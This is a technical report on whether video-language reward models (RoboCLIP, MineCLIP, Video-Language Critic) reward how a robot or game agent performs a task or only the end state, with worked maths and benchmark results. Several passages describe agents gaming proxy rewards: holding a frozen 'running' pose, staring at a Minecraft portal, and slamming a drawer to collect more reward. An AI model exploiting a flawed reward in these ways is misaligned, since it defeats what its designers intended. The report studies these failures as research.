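# Do video-language rewards capture how a task is performed, or only how it ends?

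## The question, and what is needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. Over many episodes, the agent's policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) shifts towards whatever brings the most total reward. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designer wants, so it will learn a badly specified task as readily as a well-specified one.

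In a simulator, the designer can often compute a reward from the true state of the world, which this report calls the task reward. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lifting an object, where a useful reward grows with the object's height. Outside a simulator that height is hard to obtain, and for many tasks nobody has a formula. A newer idea is to film the agent and have a pretrained network score how well the film matches a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or a demonstration, which is another video of someone doing the task. A network that has learned from videos paired with text and can produce such a score is called a video-language model. RoboCLIP uses a frozen model, meaning one that gets no further training. MineCLIP learned from Minecraft videos, and Video-Language Critic trains its network further to make the scores suit this use.

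Video is appealing because it can show a drawer being shut, while a photograph of the shut drawer shows only the end state, meaning how the scene looks when the episode is over. However, a network can process every frame of a video and still produce a score that mostly reflects the last few.

### From two embeddings to a reward

The training recipe comes from CLIP, a model for still images and text that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, so that a picture and a sentence become directly comparable. Training is contrastive. Take a batch of N images with their captions: there are N × N ways to pair an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings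 of real pairs point in similar directions and those of wrong pairs do not. In a batch of four, that means pulling four pairs together and pushing twelve apart. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For video, a clip replaces the image. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP on narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, matching segments of video with the words spoken over them. S3D, the network inside RoboCLIP, learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions.

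This objective penalises only confusions within a batch. Suppose a clip of someone closing a drawer shares its batch with clips of frying onions and pruning roses. The encoder can find the right caption just by recognising the drawer, and the direction the drawer moves doesn't affect the training loss. A network can therefore do well in training without encoding order or movement, so whether it encodes them has to be measured.

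Using the network's similarity score as a reward also requires deciding when the agent receives it. RoboCLIP gives the agent zero at every step until the last, then a single score for the whole episode. MineCLIP scores snippets of 16 frames and gives rewards during the episode. In both cases, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize the reward.

### Scoring one frame at a time

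The natural comparison is a method that uses no video. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used unmodified CLIP to train a simulated humanoid. The method, VLM-RM, renders the current state as an image at each step, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that image and a task sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

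This works surprisingly well for held poses. The humanoid reached a 100% success rate at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. A human rater watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. Rocamonde and colleagues concede that this protocol is very basic and might be biased. The result also depends on the simulator's textures, the camera position and the CLIP model. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. With three smaller CLIP models, the humanoid never succeeded at kneeling.

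The humanoid did less well on three other poses, reaching 64% for hands on hips and zero for both crossed arms and standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that hands on hips and crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell apart, and that the humanoid's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg. Neither explanation involves motion, so a video model could fail in the same ways.

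VLM-RM also has difficulty rewarding motion, because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over the episode and each reward depends on one frame alone. If the best-scoring frame earns m, an episode of T steps can earn at most T × m, and only by staying in that frame throughout. For the sentence "a humanoid robot running", a real run earns less than a frozen mid-stride pose would, because some of the postures it passes through look less like a picture of running. Gravity may prevent the agent from holding that pose, but the reward still favours it. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example, explaining that running requires the legs to alternate, but maximising image-text similarity leads the agent to repeat the one pose that best matches the word.

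Rocamonde and colleagues restrict their experiments to tasks with a goal state and suggest video encoders as a way to move beyond such tasks. The hope that video-language rewards can capture how a task is performed starts from that suggestion.

### One drawer, three demands

Capturing how a task is performed involves several abilities, and a model may have one without the others. An example with a single drawer can distinguish them.

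A video of a robot arm closing a drawer, played backwards, shows the arm opening it. Both versions contain exactly the same frames, but a score for how well a video matches "robot closing green drawer" should be higher for the original. This requires order sensitivity, which means that the score changes when the same frames appear in a different order. A model that averages its frame embeddings is not order-sensitive, however many frames it uses. But order sensitivity is a modest requirement. A model can pass a reversal test even if its score depends only on the last frame, because one version ends with the drawer shut and the other with it open.

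In the next comparison, one film shows an arm pushing the drawer shut, and the other shows an arm waving in front of a drawer that was shut all along. The last frames match, so a score based on the ending gives both films full marks. Telling them apart calls for motion sensitivity, meaning that the score depends on movement between frames and not only on what each frame contains. There is a shortcut here too, though a weaker one, because the first frame shows an open drawer in one film and a shut drawer in the other. A strict test has to remove such clues or use a task like walking, where the first and last frames may look much alike.

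The hardest comparison is between easing the drawer shut and slamming it. Both films begin with an open drawer and end with a shut one, and in both the arm pushes the drawer in the same direction. They differ in manner, the way the agent carries out a task when the end state is the same. The force isn't visible on film, so the difference shows only in how far the drawer moves between frames and perhaps in a rebound at the end.

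The sentence "robot closing green drawer" is equally true of the gentle push and the slam, so a model that scores them alike is not wrong. Rocamonde and colleagues make the general point that a reward will be wrong if the text leaves out part of what the human intends. A fair test of manner therefore has to specify the manner, either in words ("gently") or through a demonstration. If the model still scores the two films alike, the error is in the model.

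### Four kinds of task

Tasks differ in which of these demands they put to the test.

| Kind of task | Example | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the end state | Kneeling; a drawer that must be shut | Recognising a scene; none of the three demands |
| Consists of motion | Walking, twirling | Motion sensitivity |
| Depends on history | Placing books on a shelf in a set order | Order sensitivity |
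| Right end, wrong manner | A drawer slammed shut | Manner |

Luo and colleagues divide their humanoid tasks more coarsely, into static ones (standing, sitting and balancing) and dynamic ones (walking, running, stairs and slopes). This division is enough to show where judging from single images should be difficult, but not to distinguish a model that detects movement from one that also detects how well the movement is done.

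The boundaries depend on what the designer wants as much as on the task. If the designer only wants the drawer shut, closing it belongs in the first row. It belongs in the third if the arm must first put something inside, since the closed drawer looks the same either way, and in the fourth if the drawer holds glasses and must be closed gently. Some tasks also involve two requirements. For example, a clockwise twirl played backwards is an anticlockwise twirl, so a sentence that names the direction tests order as well as motion.

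A video-language reward can teach an agent a task from the first row without meeting any of the three demands, so success on such a task is weak evidence that the video helped. Many standard test tasks belong in that row or are scored as if they did.

### What the benchmarks count as success

Meta-World is a set of 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as pushing, opening drawers and pressing buttons. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) typically defines success as bringing the relevant object within a small distance of its goal position, such as 5.5 centimetres for closing a drawer and 3 for opening one. A few tasks add a condition, such as requiring the arm to have grasped the stick it pushes with. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), the object needs to be within that distance at only one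 moment of the episode. A drawer that slams shut and bounces open again therefore counts as closed.

Meta-World's task reward takes more into account than its success measure. For closing a drawer, the reward also depends on the gripper's position, and for placing an object on a shelf, it includes terms that help the arm avoid hitting the shelf. But the main figure reported is usually the success rate averaged over tasks, as *Meta-World+* (2025) describes it. When a video-language reward raises this rate, the agent has reached more goals, but the rate contains almost no information about how it reached them.

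HumanoidBench gives a simulated humanoid 27 tasks, 12 in locomotion and 15 in whole-body manipulation. Its measures take movement into account. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the walking reward at every step by multiplying terms for head height, an upright torso, low control effort and forward speed. The effort term can lower the reward by at most a fifth. Luo and colleagues give the success threshold for both walking and running as 700 out of 1,000 points over the episode.

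No term in the walking or running formula concerns the legs. A humanoid that hopped or shuffled forward at the right speed with its head up could get the maximum score for speed and posture. The walking task gives the full speed score at one metre per second or faster, so a sprint also qualifies. The running task works the same way, with a threshold of five metres per second. HumanoidBench can therefore show whether a reward helps an agent keep moving rather than freeze in a pose, but a high return is weak evidence of a good gait.

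MineCLIP comes from MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark with two types of task. For the 1,581 programmatic tasks, such as harvesting materials or fighting monsters, a function of the current game state determines whether the agent has succeeded. The 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, have no such function, so Fan and colleagues use MineCLIP to estimate success. They report good agreement with human judgement on the tasks they checked. But in their experiments on creative tasks, MineCLIP also supplies the reward, so a high success rate could partly reflect an agent that has learned to score well with MineCLIP without doing the task, which only people watching the videos can rule out.

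## What the three main designs compute

A scorer's design limits what its score can depend on. If a network merges its frames by a rule that ignores order, training cannot make it sensitive to order. Reading the architecture is therefore a quick first test of whether a reward could capture how an agent performs a task. One version of MineCLIP fails this test because it merges frames by such a rule.

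MineCLIP dates from 2022, RoboCLIP from 2023 and Video-Language Critic from 2024. Stronger video models have appeared since, but current methods derive from these three and involve the same choices about how many frames to use, how to merge them, how to compare the result with the task, and when to reward the agent.

| Design | Frames behind one score | Part of the episode they cover | When the agent gets a score |
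|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 16 | The latest 16 frames | At every step |
| RoboCLIP | 32 | The whole episode | Once, at the end |
| Video-Language Critic | 12 | Everything up to the present step | At every step |

Spreading a similar number of frames over more of an episode captures less detail. Sixteen consecutive frames can show a drawer bouncing back, but nothing that the agent did earlier. Twelve frames spread over a 120-step episode cover the whole history, but they are about ten steps apart, so they can miss a bounce that lasts five steps.

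### An average has no order

The simplest way to embed a video is to encode each frame separately and average the results. MineCLIP and Video-Language Critic both build on *CLIP4Clip* (2021), a system for video retrieval (finding the video in a collection that best fits a sentence). Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues write in *Video-Language Critic* (2024) that averaging was good enough for retrieval and that a more elaborate way of merging the frames brought no benefit. Fan and colleagues trained one version of MineCLIP that uses this averaging method.

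Call the frame embeddings f₁ to f_T and the text embedding g. The score is

s = g · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T) / T

and since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, neither does s. Layers that come after the average cannot repair this, because they receive the same input for every ordering. (MineCLIP has two such layers.) Better frame embeddings do not help either, since the argument holds whatever numbers they contain.

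Suppose, for example, that a video has two frames, the first showing an open drawer, with embedding (1, 0), and the second a shut drawer, with embedding (0, 1). The sentence about closing the drawer has embedding (0.6, 0.8). The average of the two frames is (0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the sentence embedding gives a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. If the video runs backwards, so that the drawer opens, the average and the score stay the same.

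Unequal weights change that. If the earlier frame has a weight of 0.2 and the later one 0.8, the closing film scores 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the opening film scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. This scorer is order-sensitive by definition and would pass a reversal test, but only because the later frame has more weight. The shut drawer fits the sentence better than the open one, so the film that ends with it scores higher.

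In the film of an arm waving in front of a drawer that was shut all along, both frames are (0, 1). It scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.80, more than the film in which the arm closes the drawer. No choice of positive weights fixes this, because each frame contributes separately and a frame with a shut drawer always contributes more than one with an open drawer. To register a change, a scorer has to compute something from two or more frames jointly before it adds anything up.

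### Filters that span several frames

S3D, the network inside RoboCLIP, combines information from neighbouring frames starting in its first layer. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* to recognise actions in video with less computation. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch, and the weights determine which pattern produces a high output. For video, a filter can also extend over several frames. S3D replaces such a filter with two applied in sequence. The first covers a patch within one frame, and the second covers the same spot in neighbouring frames.

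The split reduced the parameters from 12.06 million in the parent network, I3D, to 8.77 million. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% on Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips showing 400 kinds of action.

Averaging ignores the order of frames, but a filter across time can first turn the direction of movement into a difference in size. Suppose one spot in the image has the value 0 when the drawer front is elsewhere and 1 when the front is there. As the drawer moves, four frames give 0, 0, 1, 1. A filter that subtracts each value from the next gives 0, 1, 0. Like most networks of its kind, S3D then sets negative values to zero, which changes nothing here, and the average is 1/3. If the film is played backwards, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0, the filter gives 0, −1, 0, and the average after zeroing is 0.

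The zeroing is essential. Without it, the differences would add up to the last value minus the first, and everything in between would cancel.

S3D applies many such filters in sequence. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.video.s3d*, the first filter across time spans seven frames and the later ones span three. The network halves the number of time steps three times. Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained the version of S3D that RoboCLIP uses. In *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, they report that it turns 32 frames into four time slots, each holding a 6 × 6 grid of positions with 1,024 numbers per position. The network then averages over all positions and all four slots, and a linear layer reduces the resulting 1,024 numbers to an embedding of 512. The page for the released weights, *S3D HowTo100M*, confirms the averaging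 step.

Because nothing but a linear layer follows the average, the similarity score also breaks up into an average. Write h₁ to h₄ for the four slots, W for the linear layer and z for the task embedding. Leaving out any constant term,

z · W(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/4 = (z · Wh₁ + z · Wh₂ + z · Wh₃ + z · Wh₄)/4

RoboCLIP in effect scores each quarter of the video separately and takes the mean. The last quarter has no larger fixed weight than the first, so if RoboCLIP's total score depends mostly on the ending, the averaging is not the cause. Swapping the scores of two quarters leaves the mean unchanged, so the order of events can affect the total only if the individual scores already reflect that order.

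A short movement fits inside a slot, so the filters can produce different numbers for an arm moving left and an arm moving right before the slots are averaged. But if each slot held information only about its own eight frames, averaging would lose the order of distant stages. Suppose a robot touches a red button near the start of the episode and a green one near the end, leaving no trace on either. One slot would register the red touch and another the green, and the mean would be the same if the robot had touched them in the opposite order.

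The slots are less isolated than that. In PyTorch's version, the number of frames that can influence one value grows from seven after the first filter to 23 after the second halving, 67 after the third and 99 at the end. A clip has 32 frames, so every slot could in principle register all of it. The implementation that RoboCLIP uses may differ in detail, but it also reduces 32 frames to four slots. Nearby frames influence a slot through many combinations of filter positions, while the most distant frames influence it only through positions near the filters' outer edges. S3D could therefore learn the order of distant stages, but its architecture makes that much harder than learning short movements.

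Xie and colleagues also built a variant with gating, in which an average over the whole clip determines how strongly each kind of feature counts. Gating spreads information across the clip, but only as an average, which reflects which features were present but not the order in which they appeared.

Sontakke and colleagues store 128 frames per episode but give S3D only 32, the number in each clip it was trained on. Anything that happens entirely between two of the remaining frames is lost before S3D receives the video. If the robot slams a drawer, this could include the rebound.

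### What S3D's training asked of it

The network learned from *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 136 million clips from 1.22 million narrated instructional videos. The clips cover more than 23,000 tasks, and each is paired with an automatic transcript of the narration. No one had to write captions, but narrators often talk about a step before or after they perform it, and about half of the pairs don't match.

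The training method, MIL-NCE, copes with this by allowing each clip several possible narrations. A clip lasts 3.2 seconds, or 32 frames at ten per second, and its candidates are the narrations closest to it in time. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clip and g(y) that of a narration. For clip i, let Pᵢ be the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y)) over the candidate pairs, and let Nᵢ be the same kind of sum over wrong pairs, which combine clips and narrations from different examples in the batch. Training maximises

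Σᵢ log [ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Nᵢ) ]

One good match among the candidates is enough to make Pᵢ large. If one of five candidates has a dot product of 3 with the clip and the others have 0, Pᵢ is e³ + 4 ≈ 24.1, and the good match contributes 20.1 of that. Retrieval worked best with three to five candidates.

This is a sensible way to handle imprecise narration, but it also makes timing less precise. A narration about the next step counts as a possible match for the present one, so the loss does little to train the network to separate neighbouring steps of the same task. The mismatched pairs mostly come from other videos, and the network can usually reject them by subject matter alone.

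The text encoder paired with S3D ignores word order. It turns each word into a list of numbers and, for each position in the list, keeps the largest value from any word, which is the same whatever order the words come in. "Red button then green button" and "green button then red button" therefore get identical embeddings. A designer who specifies a RoboCLIP task in words cannot ask for one order over the other, even if the video encoder distinguishes them perfectly. The text can still specify direction through word choice, as with "opening" and "closing".

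Miech and Alayrac's team deliberately chose a text encoder that ignores word order. The encoders they tried that process words in sequence did worse. On YouCook2, a set of cooking videos, the correct clip appeared among the top ten results 35.0% of the time with the order-blind encoder, 26.7% with a Transformer and 16.6% with an LSTM, an older type of sequence model. Their explanation is that matching the main keywords is usually enough. Averaging frames was likewise enough for CLIP4Clip in retrieval tests. Retrieval rarely requires a model to distinguish two videos that contain the same things in a different order, so a designer who picks components by retrieval scores can easily end up with ones that ignore order.

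RoboCLIP takes the resulting encoders as they are. With z_d for the embedding of the task and z_v for that of the episode, the reward at step t is

r(t) = 0 for t < T, and r(T) = z_d · z_v

Unlike cosine similarity, this reward does not divide by the lengths of the embeddings. For a fixed task, an episode can therefore earn a higher reward because its embedding points in a better direction or because the embedding is longer.

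The task embedding can come from a demonstration video instead of a sentence. It then passes through the video encoder, which avoids the text encoder's loss of word order. Sontakke and colleagues combined video and text to train a robot to close a drawer when they only had a video of a robot pushing a button. They took the video's embedding, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". Because the dot product distributes over addition and subtraction, the reward is the episode's similarity to the button video, minus its similarity to "red button", plus its similarity to "green drawer". Any information about the pushing motion must come from the video term, because the two phrases name only objects.

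### MineCLIP's moving window

MineCLIP uses CLIP's image encoder to turn each frame separately into a list of 512 numbers, then merges 16 of these lists into one video embedding. Fan and colleagues trained one version that averages the frames and another that merges them by attention. An attention layer updates each frame's numbers using a weighted mixture of all the frames, with weights that depend on their contents. Two such layers can relate a frame to its neighbours, so this version can in principle detect movement. But attention alone treats the frames as an unordered set, so to detect order the network also needs position embeddings, which are numbers added to each frame to mark its place in the sequence.

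Separating the frame encoder from the merger saves a great deal of computation. When the window moves forward by one step, 15 of the 16 frames stay the same, and the program can reuse their embeddings. S3D would have to recompute the whole window. The drawback is that MineCLIP compares embeddings, which only summarize the frames, whereas S3D compares the frames themselves. If a drawer moves by a few pixels and CLIP's image encoder gives both positions nearly the same embedding, the later layers can barely detect the movement. Fan and colleagues trained only the last two layers of the image encoder, so its embeddings remain close to those CLIP learned from still pictures.

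The time between frames also differs between training and use as a reward. In training, the 16 frames came from clips of 8 to 16 seconds, so neighbouring frames were roughly half a second to a second apart. As a reward, MineCLIP receives the agent's latest 16 frames. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so if each frame is one step, the 16 frames cover 0.8 seconds, and movements would look ten to twenty times slower than in training.

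To turn the output into a reward, Fan and colleagues have MineCLIP compare the window with the goal and with several wrong sentences. For "shear a sheep", the wrong ones might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The result is a probability P that the goal is the sentence that fits. With N sentences in all, the reward they call DIRECT is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four sentences, a probability of 0.70 gives a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.20 gives none because it is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The choice of wrong sentences affects which differences matter to the score. A single frame is enough to tell a sheep from a cow. Shearing and hunting involve different actions, but the agent starts with shears for one and a sword for the other, so a single frame may be enough to tell them apart too.

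Nothing before the window can affect its score. If a task requires the agent to put something into a chest and then close it, a window that shows only the closing gets the same score whether the chest is full or empty. Earlier windows earn their own rewards, but the agent's total is the sum of these rewards and, as with frames, order doesn't change the sum. An agent that performs the stages in the wrong order therefore gets the same total, except for the effects of windows that span two stages and of the discount that makes later rewards count for less.

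DIRECT worked for animals and monsters but caused trouble with objects that stay put. Agents learned to stare at a portal without approaching it, much as a humanoid can profit from freezing in the pose that best fits the word "running". For these tasks Fan and colleagues pay for improvement instead, with a reward called DELTA:

r_t = P_t − P_(t−1)

Two neighbouring windows together cover 17 frames, so each reward still depends only on the recent past. Without discounting, the terms cancel over an episode, leaving a total that depends only on the first and last windows: (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_(T−1)) = P_T − P₀. The discount of 1% per step makes the cancellation incomplete and gives the agent some reason to reach a high probability early and keep it. DELTA's total reward still largely compares the end of the episode with its beginning, even though the underlying scorer might respond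 to movement throughout.

The choice of reward formula had a large effect on training. The agent successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts with DIRECT, but never with DELTA or with the plain probability P as the reward. It milked a cow in 64.5% of attempts with DIRECT, 8.6% with plain P and 7.6% with DELTA. Success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the video encoder captures, unless the runs being compared use the same reward formula.

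### Reading the frames and the sentence together

Video-Language Critic also encodes each frame separately but merges the frames differently. It uses 12 frames spaced across the video so far, which lets it account for what happened at the start. Each frame has a position embedding. A Transformer, a network built from attention layers, takes the frame embeddings and the sentence embedding together and outputs a score directly, without first compressing the video into a single embedding.

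Alakuijala and colleagues rejected averaging because judging progress on a task requires more sensitivity to time than retrieval does. They point out that reversing a video should usually change the reward a good deal. They rejected separate embeddings because, in their experiments, the video embedding lost too much of the information that matters for completing the task. This may be because a video embedding computed without the sentence has to keep the information needed to judge any sentence it might be compared with. When the sentence is part of the input, the network can give more weight to the frames and objects the sentence describes.

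The evidence for joint reading comes from 19 test cases in VLMBench, a simulated robotics benchmark. The videos in each case start from the same scene but show the robot grasping different objects, and only one video fits the instruction. The model gets a case right if it scores that video highest. With otherwise equal settings, joint reading was right 80.0% of the time and separate embeddings 60.0%. When the researchers no longer used failed attempts only as wrong matches, the results were closer, at 76.8% and 72.6%.

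Each of the 19 cases is worth about five percentage points, so the smaller gap means little. The test also concerns which object the robot grasps, and a model could do well by recognising the cyan object in the gripper in the last frame. The result therefore supports joint reading as a way of connecting words to objects, but provides almost no evidence about frame order. Both models in the comparison merged frames with a Transformer, so plain averaging wasn't tested. The case against it rests on the argument about reversed videos, which the proof above confirms.

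The training loss has two parts. The first is contrastive, like CLIP's. For a batch of N videos v and captions c, with S as the network's score, the version that picks a caption for each video is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp S(vᵢ, cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(vᵢ, cⱼ) ]

In a batch of two, if the right caption scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss for that video is 0.13. If both captions score the same, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A second version of the loss works in reverse, picking a video for each caption, and the final loss is the average of the two. Failed attempts, when available, are added without captions as extra wrong videos.

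The second part concerns how the score develops within a successful video. Write v(1:t) for the video up to frame t. The ranking term is

(α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, S(vᵢ(1:t), cᵢ) − S(vᵢ(1:t+1), cᵢ))

The penalty applies to any fall in the score when the video gets one frame longer. If the scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 as frames are added, the only fall is from 0.4 to 0.3, so the falls sum to 0.1. Alakuijala and colleagues set the weight α to 33, which makes the penalty 3.3 before averaging over the batch. On the 19 test cases, this setting raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

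A score that never changes fully satisfies the ranking term, so the incentive for the score to rise comes from the contrastive part, which pushes the score of a success with its own caption above the scores of wrong matches. A successful attempt and a failed one can begin with the same frames, and their scores are the same until the frames differ. For the success to end with a higher score, either its score must then rise or the failure's must fall. The loss allows both because the ranking term covers only successful videos, so training encourages a rising score but does not guarantee one.

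For the Meta-World experiments, the researchers produced failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. These attempts fail because the robot never gets the object to its goal. The wrong videos include no careless successes, so this training does not teach the network to score a slammed drawer below one closed gently.

The way the score becomes a reward could even favour slamming the drawer, because a faster closing leaves more steps in which to collect reward. At each step the agent receives the score for the episode so far, which the researchers have shifted to start at zero and rescaled. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, even if the drawer shuts earlier, and the score is 0 until the drawer shuts, then 1.2 per step after a gentle closing or 1.0 after a slam. An agent that slams the drawer shut at step 20 collects 80 points over the remaining 80 steps,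 while one that eases it shut at step 60 collects 48 over the remaining 40.

In the experiments, the agent received a reward for success in addition to the video score. Alakuijala and colleagues added a simulator signal that equals 1 when the robot has solved the task and 0 otherwise. They weighted it 50 times as heavily as the score so that it would override the score once the agent reached the goal. Fan and colleagues also added a success reward in MineDojo's programmatic tasks. In both cases, the video score mainly helps the agent find its first successes. After that, much of the training signal comes from the simulator's success condition, which usually concerns the end state.

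### Having the means to use order, and using it

A scorer's architecture can show that it must ignore order, but not that it uses order, because training may leave the parts that could detect order unused. Xie and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training I3D, the model S3D was derived from, on videos in normal order and then testing it on videos played forwards and backwards. For comparison, they built I2D, which has the same structure except that its filters cover one frame at a time.

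| Test videos | Accuracy of I3D | Accuracy of I2D |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, forwards | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Kinetics, backwards | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Something-something, forwards | 45.8% | 34.4% |
| Something-something, backwards | 15.2% | 35.2% |

Playing the videos backwards made no difference to I3D's accuracy on Kinetics, but it cut accuracy by two thirds on Something-something, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects. Its 174 categories include pushing something from left to right and pushing it from right to left. A push to the right played backwards is a push to the left, so a network that has learned direction should mislabel the reversed clip. I3D has the same kinds of filters in both cases, but it learned to use the direction of time only when the labels required it.

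On Kinetics, I3D scored four points higher than I2D even though reversing the frames did not affect its accuracy. Its filters across time apparently helped, perhaps by detecting motion but not its direction, although the additional parameters may explain some of the gain. A network can thus be somewhat sensitive to motion and still gain nothing from frame order. In the lower layers of the Kinetics network, the weights on neighbouring frames stayed close to zero, so those filters worked almost as if they covered a single frame. The higher layers used the neighbouring frames more.

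RoboCLIP's version of S3D learned from narrations in which keywords were usually enough, so it seems closer to a model trained on Kinetics than to one trained on Something-something. This is a guess based on its training, and only tests on videos can confirm it. The same doubt applies to Video-Language Critic, even though it has position embeddings. Its Meta-World training videos show drawers being opened and closed, which are roughly the reverse of each other, but the last frame is enough to tell them apart.

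## Tests of general video-language models on order and action

Researchers can test without an agent whether a trained network uses the order of frames. They alter one thing in a set of videos with captions or questions (the order of the frames, the verb in the caption, or the number of frames) and measure how much the network's accuracy changes. Reversing the clips did not lower I3D's accuracy on Kinetics but cut it by two thirds on Something-Something. Later large video-language models learned from captions and narrations instead of action labels, so neither result shows how they behave.

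### How far one frame goes

The most drastic alteration is to discard every frame but one. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, did this with a system called the atemporal probe. It encodes each of up to 16 shuffled frames with frozen CLIP, and a small network then chooses one. The answer depends only on how well that frame's embedding matches the candidate texts.

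On MSR-VTT-MC, a test with five candidate captions per video, the probe scored 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for VideoCLIP, which processes the whole video. CLIP scored 84.8% with a single frame and without the probe's frame selection, so the choice of frame matters.

The probe also did well on NExT-QA, a benchmark designed to test causes and sequences of events. With five possible answers per question, the probe got 49.2% right and HGA, a video model that uses motion features, got 49.7%. Buch and colleagues then used the probe's errors and confidence to select questions that seem unanswerable from one frame. On those, the probe fell to 20.2%, the level of guessing, while HGA scored 44.1%. The probe had to fail there because of how the questions were selected, but HGA's score shows that some questions do need more than one frame. This difference between the two systems did not appear in their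 scores on the full benchmark.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, instead restricted the training, using only one random frame per video to train their model, Singularity. At test time, the model receives several frames but no information about their order. On DiDeMo, where the task is to find the video that matches a paragraph, Singularity ranked the right video first 53.9% of the time. CLIP4Clip, which trained on 64 frames per video, scored 42.8%. The two models performed about equally on MSRVTT, another retrieval test.

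If still frames are enough to match a caption to its video, then captions differ mostly in things a still shows, such as the people, the objects and the place. Lei and colleagues checked this on clips from Something-Something with two kinds of query. One names the object, as in "Throwing keys in the air and catching it", and the other replaces the object's name with "something". They compared Singularity with a version that reads four frames in order.

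| Query | One-frame training | Four frames in order |
|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 36.4% | 44.1% |
| Leaves the object out | 42.0% | 77.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because each query without an object matches twelve videos, which makes a hit easier. Within each row, order adds 35 points when the query names only the action and less than eight when it also names the object. The one-frame model's 42.0% is far above the 0.6% expected from guessing, so even these clips contain many static clues to the action.

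### Swapping the events, the verb or the direction of time

If a model can solve a benchmark from still frames, the benchmark doesn't test whether the model follows the order of events. In *Test of Time*, Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023) therefore made 180 simple videos with matching sentences. In one, a red circle appears before a yellow circle, and the model has to choose between that description and the same sentence with the two events swapped. In a control task, each clip shows one event and the model picks the sentence that names it.

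Seven models chose the sentence with the right order between 46% and 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Six of them scored between 87% and 100% on the control, so they could recognise the shapes and colours. The seventh, CLIP4Clip, was at chance on the control too, so its failure on order is uninformative.

VideoCLIP is the most relevant of the seven because it uses S3D features and was trained on HowTo100M, as RoboCLIP's network was. It scored 87.1% on the control and 51.1% on order. On real videos from four datasets, its accuracy on order was between 47.1% and 53.7%. VideoCLIP adds layers on top of S3D, so these results are indirect evidence about RoboCLIP, but they support the suspicion that S3D's training on narrations was more like training on Kinetics than on Something-Something.

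*Paxion* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023) used real clips from Something-Something and from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. In the antonym test, the model gets a clip of, for example, a falling book and must choose between the captions "Book falling like a rock" and "Book rising like a rock". In the reversal test, it gets one caption and must choose between the original clip and the same clip played backwards. Random guessing scores 50% on both tests.

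| | Antonym, Ego4D | Antonym, Something-Something | Reversal, Ego4D | Reversal, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8% | 51.8% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3% | 70.2% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Singularity, four-frame version | 47.0% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Humans | 92% | 96% | 78% | 90% |

All three models did much better when the wrong caption had a different object, so unfamiliar video does not explain the failures. The human scores come from the researchers' own judgments of 50 clips per test. Even people miss about a fifth of the reversals in Ego4D, probably because actions like wiping look similar in both directions.

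The four-frame version of Singularity reached 77.0% on queries without objects after Lei and colleagues trained it on Something-Something. Without that training, it could not distinguish a clip from its reversal. Its design allowed it to use order, but its original training on captioned images and videos had not taught it to.

### Why matching captions teaches so little about order

Bagad and colleagues blame contrastive training, in which recognising the objects is enough to reject most wrong pairs. The contrastive loss for a video is −log(exp(s⁺) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)), where s⁺ is the right sentence's score and the sum covers the scores of all the sentences, including the right one.

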